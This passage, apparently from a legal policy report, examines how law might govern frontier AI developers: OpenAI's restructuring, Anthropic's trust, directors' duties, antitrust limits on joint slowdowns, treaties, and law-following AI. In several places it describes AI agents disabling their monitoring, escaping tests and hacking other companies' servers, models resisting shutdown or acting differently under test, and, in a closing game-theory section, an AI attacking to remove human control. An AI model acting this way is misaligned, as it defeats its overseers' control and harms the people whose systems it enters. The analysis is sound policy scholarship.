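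The trial took place in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. A claim for breach of trust had to be brought within three years, and Musk sued in August 2024, so any such claim that arose before August 2021 was too late.

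So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promise. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal immediately. As of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), the court had not granted it, his competition claims were continuing, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

The time limit is a serious obstacle for any donor. A charity can drift from its purpose in small steps, and by the time the change is obvious, the first steps may be too old to challenge. California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is another reason public enforcement is more useful.

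### What the attorneys general obtained

In April 2025 a group of charities, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring and move its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Their proposal followed California's approach in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became businesses and the state made them hand over their full value to new foundations. That approach protects a charity's money, but Dorff argued that OpenAI's most important asset was its control over a leading AI developer, and that no payment could replace it.

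OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit, and the nonprofit would keep control of it. In October, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object in return for a list of undertakings. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these on safety:

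- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
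- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

Suppose OpenAI's directors learn that a model sometimes disables its monitoring, and that fixing this would delay a release and cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors have promised not to consider them.

Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and he can hire experts at its expense to review the change. OpenAI must also warn him of any material change to the safety committee's authority. But the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to tell him when the committee approves a risky release,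 so he may have to ask.

The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He could also sue the nonprofit's directors for failing in their duties. He would struggle to prove a breach, because a promise to consider only the mission is partly about what directors are thinking. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who include a former OpenAI employee, asks the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons when it makes decisions. The claims reported in Bonta's November 2026 suit do not include a breach of the memorandum.

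The campaigners found other weaknesses. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so if the nonprofit overruled the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they belonged to. OpenAI had a year to increase the number of nonprofit-only directors from one to two. A document that apparently defines the committee's powers is not public. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer faster development.

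Investors can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit can make removal difficult because it holds 26% of the shares. If it votes against a removal, investors need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. To test this claim, outsiders would need to know who made particular decisions, such as whether the committee or the managers ordered the September 2026 pause in training.

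### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation but was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's. Anthropic filed a registration statement on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

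Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a private company they need 2% of the shares, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* estimates Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 2% would be worth $30 billion. Listing would therefore let far more shareholders sue, including charities that buy shares for that purpose. They would seldom win, because courts accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement might have made.

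Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable for doing so. Anthropic therefore created a trust whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors. Under the original design, it was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

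The share-sale filing describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own. It nominates a fourth, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Shareholders elect the other three, and the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes. Each founder has an equal say in how to use those votes, so four of them can decide who fills those three seats.

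| | OpenAI | Anthropic after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit | The trust chooses three, shareholders choose three, and the trust and a board committee agree on one |
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission only | Shareholders' interests, people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can overrule managers on a release | The nonprofit's safety committee; the company's board | The board |
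| Who can enforce the public purpose in court | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit; shareholders | Shareholders |

The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them. If the fourth director sided with the founders, the trust's three directors would lose the vote.

The trust's powers can also change. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique that appeared before the share-sale filing, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic had not published. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's certificate as it stood in October and concluded that it must be in the still-secret trust agreement. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and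 employees together overrule the trust after listing. The trust therefore seems to offer more protection against outside investors than against the people who run the company.

The founders' voting power can end. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if the company that holds this power has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row. After the transition, the founders' special share and the employees' shares disappear, which would make the trust much more important.

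### The directors' duty to watch for danger

Delaware law also requires directors to watch for serious risks, whether or not their company has a public purpose. This is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. Carelessness is not enough, and courts dismiss most claims that directors breached the duty.

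In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued after three people died from listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit get past that stage because the board had no committee for food safety, the company's most important risk, and did not discuss it regularly. The board's minutes also contained no sign that directors had heard about the reports of contamination that managers had received. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a judge let a suit by Boeing's shareholders go ahead in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

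The boards of frontier developers could hardly argue that losing control of an AI agent is a minor risk. OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee and Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so their directors would probably satisfy the duty to have a system for monitoring such risks. They are more exposed to liability if they ignore the warnings that system produces. If engineers told the board that agents could switch off their own monitoring, and the directors knowingly did nothing, shareholders would have some basis for a claim.

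*Caremark* claims, however, usually concern broken laws rather than bad judgement about business risks. Hackers had used software made by SolarWinds to enter government networks, and shareholders sued the company's directors. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke the law. A statute such as SB 53 therefore strengthens the directors' duty, because once the law requires a developer to follow its safety framework, directors who ignore reports of violations are ignoring illegal conduct.

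The duty does little for the public directly. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people it hurt.

### What investors must be told

If a company describes its risks misleadingly in its registration statement, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, such as a chief executive's post on social media, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

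CBS News reports that nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, including the possibility that its models could "resist shutdown". Such warnings protect a company only if it is honest about what has already happened. In a 2021 case against Google's parent, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has materialised. A developer whose agents have broken into other companies' computers therefore risks misleading investors if it tells them only that this might happen.

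The Boeing case is the closest precedent on safety. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million to settle a federal claim that, after the first 737 MAX crash, it had assured investors the plane was safe while knowing of a problem with the flight-control software. Boeing did not admit wrongdoing.

Private suits can cost far more. In March 2026 a jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors in 2022 with posts about his planned purchase of the company. After one of those posts, the share price fell 9.7% that day. The shareholders' lawyer estimates that the verdict could cost $2.6 billion, though no court has ordered Musk to pay that sum and he is appealing, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). If a false safety claim inflated the price of a $1.5 trillion company by 1%, investors would have overvalued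 it by $15 billion. Those who bought at the inflated price could claim part of that, probably far more than any penalty under SB 53.

However, the damages depend on the share price, not on the danger. A false safety claim that investors don't care about may cost the company nothing under these rules, even if it put thousands of people at risk. The rules also allow a company to follow a dangerous plan as long as it describes the plan accurately. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate.

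### Whether these structures survive commercial pressure

In November 2023, when the nonprofit still had full legal control of OpenAI, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The San Francisco Foundation's petition alleges that this was partly because he had been dishonest about safety processes. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board lost because it could not run the company without the staff and the money, although nobody had shown that the dismissal was unlawful. Anthropic's trust could have the same problem, since new directors can't make engineers stay.

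OpenAI's restructuring is better evidence for legal controls. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion could ask for their money back if OpenAI failed to convert by October 2026. Despite that pressure, OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the nonprofit's control after two attorneys general intervened. Not For Private Gain describes the result as a substantial improvement on the original proposal but worse than the old structure, under which the nonprofit alone was to govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

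Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes give up money, as when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But its managers made that choice, so it is weak evidence of whether the trust would stop managers who wanted to take the money. By early October 2026, loops reports, the trust had three directors in place and one vacancy. If those three voted against the other three directors, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

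Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI and offer little guidance. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer safeguards would lead American developers to weaken their own.

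Attorneys general had unusual leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because the company needed them not to object. Anthropic needs no comparable consent to list its shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews whether a company has disclosed enough to investors, but it cannot require a stronger trust or a safer model.

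## Agreements to slow down or to share safeguards

A developer that holds a model back for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described industry leaders as converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. An agreement among developers would deal with this problem, but American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

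### The calls to pace development

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement did not ask for a pause. Comments in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* suggest that the signatories agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the arrangements themselves before the government stepped in.

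Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a fuller proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

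Developers could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that exploits software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass safety tests before its developer took it further. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei also suggested limits on training computation and on the use of AI to improve AI, and accepted that some of this might need a government waiver of antitrust rules.

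Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That is a good argument about dangers to customers, but buyers may not object to a model that attacks other people's computers.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as automatically illegal (*per se*), and normally refuse to hear the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements case by case under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, the defendants may show that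 it helps competition, and the court weighs the two.

An agreement to delay models looks like a limit on output. The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and that so many products are dangerous that an exception for them would amount to repealing the statute. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that a court might also reject a safety defence from AI developers, even under the rule of reason.

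The decision rules out the argument that competition is too dangerous for an industry, but developers can still argue that an agreement improves competition, for instance by letting customers compare models on safety. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because a league needs some common rules to exist, but it found the limit unlawful.

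Lawyers disagree about how much this helps. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and are lawful "ancillary restraints", meaning limits that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In his view, they could have announced joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a side effect. This is sensible advice for a real joint project, but a judge would probably conclude that delay was the purpose if the protocols contained little else.

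A company's lawyers have to consider what happens if they wrongly conclude that an agreement is legal under antitrust law. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Executives can go to prison for the most blatant violations.

### Three agreements, from safest to riskiest

Suppose the five largest American developers are considering three agreements.

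| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each tells the others how an agent escaped and how to stop it | Low | Nobody promises to produce less |
| All use the same test of hacking ability | Low to moderate | It depends on what happens to a model that fails |
| All stop large training runs for six months | High | The agreement limits output directly |

*Sharing incident data.* In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A report on the flaw an AI agent exploited, the traces it left and the repair contains much the same kind of information. The antitrust risk grows if the report also mentions release dates or training budgets, which would help the companies coordinate commercially. A 2015 statute goes further and exempts exchanges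 of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but it has an expiry date, so lawyers need to check that it is still in force.

Even low-risk cooperation may not happen. Just Security blames antitrust fears for the lack of a joint response to foreign companies that copy American models by distillation. It is hard to know how much of the inaction was due to fear of a lawsuit and how much to reluctance to help a competitor.

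*Adopting a common test* carries little risk if each developer decides for itself what to do with the result. But if the five agree that nobody will release a model that fails, they can set the pass mark so that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails. Something similar happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited more than 200 people to join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, and a jury's verdict against the leading steel company stood.

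A common test can also be unlawful because it is too lenient. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The five developers should therefore leave each company free to exceed the standard, and preferably let an independent body write it.

*Pausing together.* Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on that model and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier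 to defend, although one company's failed test still halts another company's work.

A pact directly between the developers is the riskiest version, because a court may well hold it illegal *per se*. They would want duties to notify, inspections and penalties for quitting so that they could trust one another, but those clauses would be the best evidence in court of an unlawful agreement.

### Lawful routes

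*Standard-setting* is the most ordinary route. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for those that notify the government. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. It suits joint testing, but a promise to do less research hardly counts as joint research. The limit on damages for a standards body also does not cover the companies that take part in it.

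*Joint petitions* have stronger protection. Since a 1961 case about railway lobbying, the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for laws, even laws that would hurt their rivals. The five developers could jointly ask Congress to ban training runs above a certain size, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to stop training until Congress passed the ban. In 1990 the Court ruled against Washington lawyers who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. It held the boycott illegal *per se*, although higher pay might have improved the defence of the poor.

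Before acting, companies can ask the Justice Department for a *review letter* stating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security warns that either often takes months, which is tolerable for a permanent testing programme but too slow for an emergency. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, though courts may find it persuasive.

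*Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act* could cover a slowdown. Officials invite companies to make an agreement that serves national defence, which under the statute includes protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and officials chair the meetings. Participants have a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under the agreement. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Unlike much of the Act, the provision has no expiry date. Using it for a slowdown would require an administration that wants one. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

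*A statute* gives the most certainty. Congress could exempt certain agreements from antitrust law, or it could order developers to stop at a stated threshold. Felstead prefers an order, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A state can also protect coordination from antitrust law if it clearly authorises the arrangement and actively supervises it, so California could in principle run a pacing scheme for the developers based there.

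### How the antitrust authorities replied

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson answered within days. Speaking for himself, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because he thought the two together would protect established companies from challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver, since his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

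Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that officials were considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats, and that any frontier laboratory could meet with them. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that none had asked to. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that three weeks later companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

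The agencies had left companies with little guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) proposed safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. By July the agencies had not replaced the guidelines, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

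Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance or quick review letters. One cited the *Professional Engineers* case and objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, since the agencies have no expertise in safety. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. As of early December, there were no reports that an exemption had become law.

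Other critics worry more about who would be in charge than about the legal form. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could easily preserve their lead, even if they sincerely fear the technology.

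A public authority could reduce this problem by setting the limits itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Developers that obeyed those limits would not need an antitrust waiver.

### What a treaty has to specify

American legislation would do little to slow a developer in China. Anthropic's institute thinks a meaningful pause would need laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. A treaty needs similar terms.

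The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it that day. Almost all of its important terms differ from those of an agreement to limit AI training.

| Term | Council of Europe convention | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|
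| Restricted activity | No specific one; governments must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Training runs above a stated number of operations |
| Verification | Governments report on their own measures | Chip counts, inspections and monitoring of data centres |
| Response to breach | Negotiation | Consequences fixed in advance, such as a halt to chip sales |
| Exit | About three months' notice | Longer notice, with inspections until the last day |

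The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI systems and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But it exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems, and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. These terms made the convention easier to sign, but it does little about a dangerous model that is still inside a laboratory.

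In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. The coalition would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, and track the chips that make such training possible. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could reach that limit in about a month, so inspectors would have to watch many fairly small data centres. A limit of 10^26 would let inspectors concentrate on sites with roughly 100,000 chips, but it would also let developers build much more capable models.

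Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for inspectors to verify compliance, and it worked better at first. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside one in Utah. Amodei's embedded evaluators could play a similar role in an AI agreement if the other side trusted them.

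*Response to breach.* The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the missile treaty by testing a forbidden missile, but its only strong response was to leave the treaty, which it did in 2019. A treaty on AI could include smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in chip supplies, so that a government doesn't have to choose between ignoring a breach and ending the agreement.

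Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A government that left an AI agreement with its chips ready could have a forbidden model within weeks or months. A longer notice period would give the other members time to react.

The United States would also have to approve the agreement and apply it in domestic law. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it. In either case, Congress would probably have to pass a statute before the agreement's limits bound private developers.

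### The American-Chinese dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The announced terms fall well short of the treaties above because they contain no limit on training, no inspections and no penalties.

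The channel could still prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly tell them that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. But US officials can pass on only what they know, and a developer may not notice an escape for days or have any legal duty to report it. Officials may also hesitate to describe a weakness that the other side could use.

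### Whether an agreement would hold

The usual objection to such agreements is that no court can force China or the United States to keep a promise about AI, so the honest side would slow down while the other continued in secret. Anthropic's institute warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

Amodei wants to avoid this by keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China and improving protection against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But China would find a slowdown less attractive with these measures, which are meant to make it safe for the United States. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to use technological barriers to curb China's AI development, Alberto reports. An offer to relax some chip controls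 in return for inspections might interest Beijing more, but it would give up part of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

Supporters of a treaty reply that neither government would have to trust the other if each could check the other's compliance. They also argue that the two share an interest, because an AI system that escapes control endangers its own country too. The shared-interest argument is persuasive for agreements to share incident reports and to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists. For agreements to slow development, it depends on whether each government expects to control its most advanced model. One that does will see cheating as a way to win, while one that fears losing control has a selfish reason to comply.

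Inspectors can enforce a high limit on computation more easily than a low one. A thousand hidden H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, so inspectors enforcing that limit could miss a site of that size without much harm. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, they would have about a month to find it.

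## Laws that AI systems themselves would follow

Treaties bind governments and statutes such as SB 53 bind companies, but neither binds an AI agent, because the law treats software as a tool. Some lawyers want to change this by having developers build agents that obey the law. Others would give capable agents a few legal rights, so that they would have something to lose by fighting humans.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

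*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Agents would have legal duties of their own to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Developers would be legally required to design agents that rigorously meet those duties, at least for high-stakes uses such as government work.

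It matters most that AI agents follow the law when they work for government, because a human official who receives an illegal order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, while an AI agent need not have either. Suing afterwards also achieves less against government, since immunities often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify, before giving AI agents any power, that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

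The appeals court ruling that let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic could discourage developers from selling the government any agent that refuses unlawful orders. Officials could apply the court's reasoning about trained refusals to such an agent, unless Congress required developers to train agents this way.

There are precedents for giving legal duties to something that is not a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an analogue in Spanish law, which, for example, puts tax duties on an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe an approach that needs no new legal status. Developers would design an agent to follow the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not those rules bind it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk makes the same comparison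 with human conduct.

Kolt and colleagues also want AI systems to use legal methods. Judges have long-standing techniques for applying vague rules to new cases, and a model could use them to interpret its developer's written instructions. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, could provide rules for when an AI agent must ask for clarification or may delegate work to another agent. The main attraction of law over a company's own list of values is that, in a democracy, the public has some say in making the law.

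### How an agent would decide

Lawyers used to assume that programmers would have to translate each law into code, which is feasible for a speed limit but not for a word like "reasonable". Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly and search for recent changes.

Suppose a retailer in Texas tells an agent to find out a competitor's wholesale prices. The agent discovers that a former employee's password still works on the competitor's server in Ireland.

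The agent needs to know which country's law to follow, which could depend on where its user, its developer or the server is. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting with the existing rules that courts use to choose between legal systems, but nobody has settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make the choice for AI. The choice hardly matters here, because using the password without permission would be illegal in both Texas and Ireland. The agent should refuse to use it and look for a lawful method.

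A harder case is a public web page whose terms forbid automated copying. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that an agent could predict what a court would decide. It should assume the case will reach court, since otherwise it might conclude that anything nobody notices is lawful. It could also consult a human lawyer, though doing so for every legal question would make agents much less efficient.

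The designer also has to decide how much legal risk an agent may accept, and the limit should depend on how serious the violation would be. An agent that stopped whenever there was a 5% chance of breaching a website's terms would be nearly useless, but a 5% chance of helping to commit a murder would be intolerable.

### Knowing the law and obeying it

Models have become much better at legal work. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But an exam shows only that a model knows the law. Kolt and colleagues found that few tests measure whether agents obey it, and several of those tests cover narrow areas such as European data protection.

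One proposal is for researchers to give AI agents realistic jobs, such as advertising a product or hiring a worker, and check whether the agents commit fraud or break labour law. Humans could do the same jobs for comparison, and other testers could try to trick the agents into breaking the law.

The limited evidence on whether AI systems obey the law is discouraging. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues in which AI systems engaged in insider trading. In 2025, OpenAI's published instructions required its models to comply with applicable laws, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Good test results would not prove that a model obeys the law outside tests, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

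The proposal's most serious weakness is that developers don't yet know how to make a model reliably do what they intend, and a legal duty to build law-following agents does not solve that problem. The duty could still keep agents that fail the tests out of government.

### Bad laws and literal obedience

Because much harmful conduct is legal, Kolt and colleagues treat obeying the law as only a minimum, which developers should combine with other safeguards. Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues write that a well-designed system clearly must not carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, and they suggest international human rights law as a guide. They admit that agents that choose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law, and they leave open what an agent should do about, say, a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power.

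For catastrophic risk, developers can avoid most of this difficulty by starting with a short list of serious crimes, because hardly anyone thinks that laws against murder or biological weapons are unjust.

Strict obedience can also do harm. A self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit would not speed even to get a dying passenger to hospital. Legislators often write rules expecting people to break them occasionally and officials to overlook it. The workshop report therefore concludes that there are probably many laws that AI agents should not obey perfectly.

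An agent could also follow the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, for example by finding a loophole that no human lawyer had noticed. Kolt and colleagues want designers to teach agents accepted methods of legal reasoning, which rule out absurd readings. They also want testers to search for loopholes. Some gaps would remain because legislators wrote the laws for humans. For example, an action that is harmless when one trader takes it may disrupt a market when millions of agents take it at once, and only a new law can fix that.

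### Rights as a reason not to attack

Designing AI agents to follow the law is useful only if developers succeed in making them obey it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein ask what law could do if developers fail and a capable AI pursues goals that humans don't share. Threatening to punish it would achieve little, because it would already expect humans to switch it off.

They describe the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. For the AI, it means permanently removing humans' power to interfere. The payoffs below show how well each side achieves its goals.

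| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets a higher payoff by attacking, whether humans attack (1,000 rather than 0) or leave it alone (5,000 rather than 3,000). The same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

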